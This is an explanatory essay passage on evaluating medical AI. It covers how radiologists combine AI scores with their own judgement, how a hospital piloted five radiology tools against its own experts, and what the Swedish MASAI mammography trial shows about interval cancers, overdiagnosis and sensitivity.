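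The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the AI's score is among patients with the condition than among those without it. The comparison has to be among patients who look the same to the radiologist, because the AI uses the same X-ray and its score partly repeats what she already knows.

Suppose 15 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint patch and estimates a 40 percent chance that the patient has it (odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67). The AI then gives 30 percent. If she knew nothing else about the patient, that score would be worrying, because it is twice the usual rate and would multiply the odds by 2.4. But suppose the AI usually gives a much higher score when a patch like this is a real sign of the condition. Among patients with such a patch, a score of 30 percent might be only half as common in those who have the condition as in those who do not. She should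 then find the score reassuring and halve her odds.

| Reader | Probability after seeing the AI's 30% |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 25% |
| Ignores the overlap | 62% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the AI's score about a quarter of its weight | 46% |

A radiologist who ignores the overlap treats the AI as a second, independent witness and becomes more worried when she should become less so. This is the error that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The other error, automation neglect, is to give the AI too little weight compared with one's own information. To measure both, they fit the equation:

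log(odds after) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds before)

A Bayesian reader has *b* and *d* equal to 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for patients who look the same to her. The equation fitted the radiologists best with a *b* of 0.26, a *d* of 0.87 and the likelihood ratio that does not account for the overlap.

The AI's advice sometimes did harm because radiologists ignored the overlap, not because they underweighted the AI. A radiologist who underweights the advice moves in the right direction, but not far enough, and still does at least as well as without it. Ignoring the overlap would be expected to push radiologists in the wrong direction in about a fifth of the readings, and in those readings the AI's predictions did move them 4.3 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgments worse, as in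 the example, where it would move the radiologist from 46 percent towards 62.

The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI is weaker than the evidence that they ignore the overlap. Some radiologists' probabilities are consistently too high or too low. When the researchers corrected for this, *b* rose to 0.59 and *d* fell to 0.62, so the radiologists gave the AI almost the same relative weight as their own information. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best.

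The Bayesian benchmark also depends on the panel, because the researchers calculated the ideal conclusion by training a model to predict the Mount Sinai verdict from the radiologist's unassisted opinion and the AI's scores. The ideal reader is therefore the one who best predicts the verdict of the panel's five specialists, including any mistakes they share.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. That conclusion depends partly on how well the AI performs alone, the result that changed most with the answer key. CheXpert is also an old model, and a better one might change how a hospital should divide cases between radiologists and the AI.

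### Hospital tools tested by the hospital's own experts

Hospitals that buy AI tools have to judge them by similar standards. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing how a large American hospital assessed five AI tools for radiology. The assessors were mostly radiologists with management duties. Two of the tools looked for breast cancer, one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, one outlined brain tumours, and one sorted chest X-rays so that radiologists could read urgent cases first.

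All five tools had impressive published scores. The bone-age tool had an AUC of 0.989, and the mammogram tool had beaten radiologists by 0.11. At first the managers looked mainly at these figures and at the qualifications of the experts who had labelled the data. They then ran pilot studies in which the hospital's own specialists supplied the right answers, and all five disappointed them. One manager called the brain tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

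A poor pilot result can mean that a tool works badly on a new hospital's images, or that the hospital's experts use different rules from the people who labelled the training data. The tool was clearly wrong about the scalp. Bone age is less clear, because radiologists judge it by comparing a child's hand with pictures in a reference atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases. One manager wondered whether the tool had simply learned a different standard.

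The managers then began to doubt their own answer key. When they displayed a brain outline their specialist had drawn, they disagreed about whether it was right and described different ways to draw it. Another manager said of the usual standard, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" Lebovitz and colleagues argue that experts handle this uncertainty with practical know-how, such as comparing several kinds of scan, but that a label records only their conclusion.

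Labels can also come from people working under artificial conditions. The managers learned that the experts who read cases for the mammogram tool had not looked at the women's earlier mammograms, which would be malpractice in real care. The developers had wanted people and AI to have the same information. But radiologists perform worse without the earlier images, so the comparison understates how well they would do with actual patients.

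The criticism of expert labels applies less to the breast tools. According to Lebovitz and colleagues' own summary, the developers had checked the mammogram tool against biopsies, and the ultrasound tool against biopsies or a doctor's diagnosis a year later. In its pilots, the hospital mostly relied on one radiologist's opinion, so it tested these tools against a weaker standard than the developers had used.

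The hospital continued working on three of the tools and was undecided about the two for breast cancer. The managers' decisions depended on how they would use each tool. They could tolerate errors from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the images. For their pilot, they relabelled an enlarged heart as "normal", which changed how many cases the tool moved up the queue. One manager objected that testing the breast tools without long-term outcomes could not show which women they had wrongly cleared.

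### How AI changed mammogram reading in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI collected such outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. They excluded 19 women from the analysis and followed the rest for two years (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

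In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

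The trial compares the AI-supported system with the earlier system as a whole. The two groups differed both in how many radiologists read each mammogram and in what the radiologists saw, so the trial cannot show how much of any improvement came from the marks on the images. It does show what happens when a screening programme adopts the AI-supported system.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found:

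sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues, counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

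| | AI-supported | Standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 29% more (p = 0.002) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 12% fewer (p = 0.41) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | +6.7 points (p = 0.03) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | no difference |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | | 44% less |

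### What a non-inferiority trial can show

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance, in this case 20 percent. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its target.

This supports the claim that AI-supported reading does not raise the interval cancer rate by more than a fifth. It does not show that the rate fell, because the confidence interval includes 1, or that the two methods are equally good. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives absolute figures equivalent to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

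Much of the publicity went further. ecancer said that AI-supported screening "reduces" later cancer diagnoses by 12 percent, and Lund University promised fewer missed cancers in the headline of *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Both may be right, since the best single estimate is a fall. But by the formula used for the Kenyan trial, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a fall of about 40 percent or more. Detecting a 12 percent fall would require roughly 600,000 women in each group.

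The design suits a programme that is short of radiologists. If the main attraction of the AI is that it saves 44 percent of the reading, a health service mostly needs to know that the saving does not lead to more missed cancers. MASAI is good evidence on that point. Whether to accept a possible increase of up to a fifth is a value judgement, like the weight given to unnecessary bail.

### Why finding more cancers can mislead

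The 29 percent rise in detection is the most striking result, and most other studies of AI in breast screening also report detection rates. In Germany, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, because they grow very slowly or not at all, or because the woman would have died of something else first. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. The woman may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit.

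A biopsy does not solve the problem, because it shows whether cells are cancerous, not whether they would have done harm. An overdiagnosed cancer therefore counts as a correct detection, which raises sensitivity and does not lower specificity. Suppose a programme detects 300 cancers and another 90 appear as interval cancers, so that sensitivity is 300 ÷ 390, or 76.9 percent. If a new method detects 60 more, the new sensitivity depends on what those 60 cancers would have done if they had not been detected.

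| What the 60 extra cancers would have done | Detected | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never caused harm | 360 | 90 | 80.0% |
| Come to light after the two years | 360 | 90 | 80.0% |
| Caused symptoms within the two years | 360 | 30 | 92.3% |

In the first row, sensitivity rises by three points even though the new method helps nobody and harms up to 60 women. The figures are the same in the second row, but there, finding the cancers early might save lives.

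MASAI showed a similar pattern. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group than in the control group, but the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent, so more than two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on the drop in interval cancers.

Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 65. Most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found later or never.

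Some evidence suggests that many of these cancers were worth finding. According to Lund University, they were mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Invasive cancers are more dangerous on average than in-situ ones, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. But a small invasive cancer that has not spread could be a dangerous one caught early or a slow one that would have stayed small, and its size at detection doesn't show which.

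Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. This is weak evidence against overdiagnosis, because in-situ cancers rarely become interval cancers. The counts imply only seven in the AI-supported group and four in the other. Sensitivity for in-situ cancer is therefore high whether a programme finds many or few, and it is a poor guide to how many extra ones the AI led radiologists to find.

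The next round of screening could provide better evidence. If AI-supported reading mostly found cancers early, the next round should find fewer in that group, and the two totals should move closer together. If the extra cancers would never have been found otherwise, the gap of 65 should persist. The comparison works only if both groups have the same kind of screening from then on.

### What interval cancers add

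Finding harmless tumours does little to lower a programme's interval cancer rate, because such tumours rarely become interval cancers. Interval cancers can also be counted in both groups of women, whatever the radiologist decided about their mammograms, so the measure avoids the selective labels of the bail cases. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so preventing them is more valuable.

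ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20 to 30 percent of these cancers on the previous mammogram. The rest presumably grew quickly or were invisible. An expert panel reviewing those mammograms would say the radiologist was right to clear the woman, but the outcome would still count against the screening. The panel's standard is fairer to the radiologist, but a health service needs the outcome to measure how well screening protects women.

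These estimates also suggest a limit on how far better reading can reduce interval cancers. If only 20 to 30 percent of them are visible on the earlier images, a 12 percent fall would be around half of the possible improvement, unless the software can detect signs that people cannot.

The kinds of interval cancer also looked more favourable with AI. There were 75 invasive cancers with AI against 89 without it, 38 larger than two centimetres against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions, which is sensible because a simple test would find none of the three differences statistically significant. All three favour AI, but they are not independent evidence because the counts overlap and come from the same 175 cancers.

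### What only deaths could settle

The interval cancer rate is still an indirect measure of what women most want from screening, which is to avoid dying of breast cancer. Finding a tumour earlier prevents a death only if treatment works better at that stage. Some interval cancers are curable when they appear, and some tumours spread before any mammogram could show them. A lower interval cancer rate would make fewer deaths likely, but confirming that deaths had been prevented would require mortality data.

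MASAI is probably too small to show this. Suppose 36 of the 355 women with cancer in the standard group die of it within ten years, and AI-supported reading prevents a tenth of such deaths. The AI-supported group would have about 32 deaths, compared with 36 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would also have to track the total number of cancers over many years, because even a clear fall in deaths would not show how many women had treatment they did not need.

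The comparison may also become harder because many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Women from the standard group who have AI-supported screening in later rounds will get some of the same benefit. Researchers could instead compare deaths between regions that adopted AI early and those that adopted it late, although these regions may differ in other ways, such as how quickly patients get treatment.
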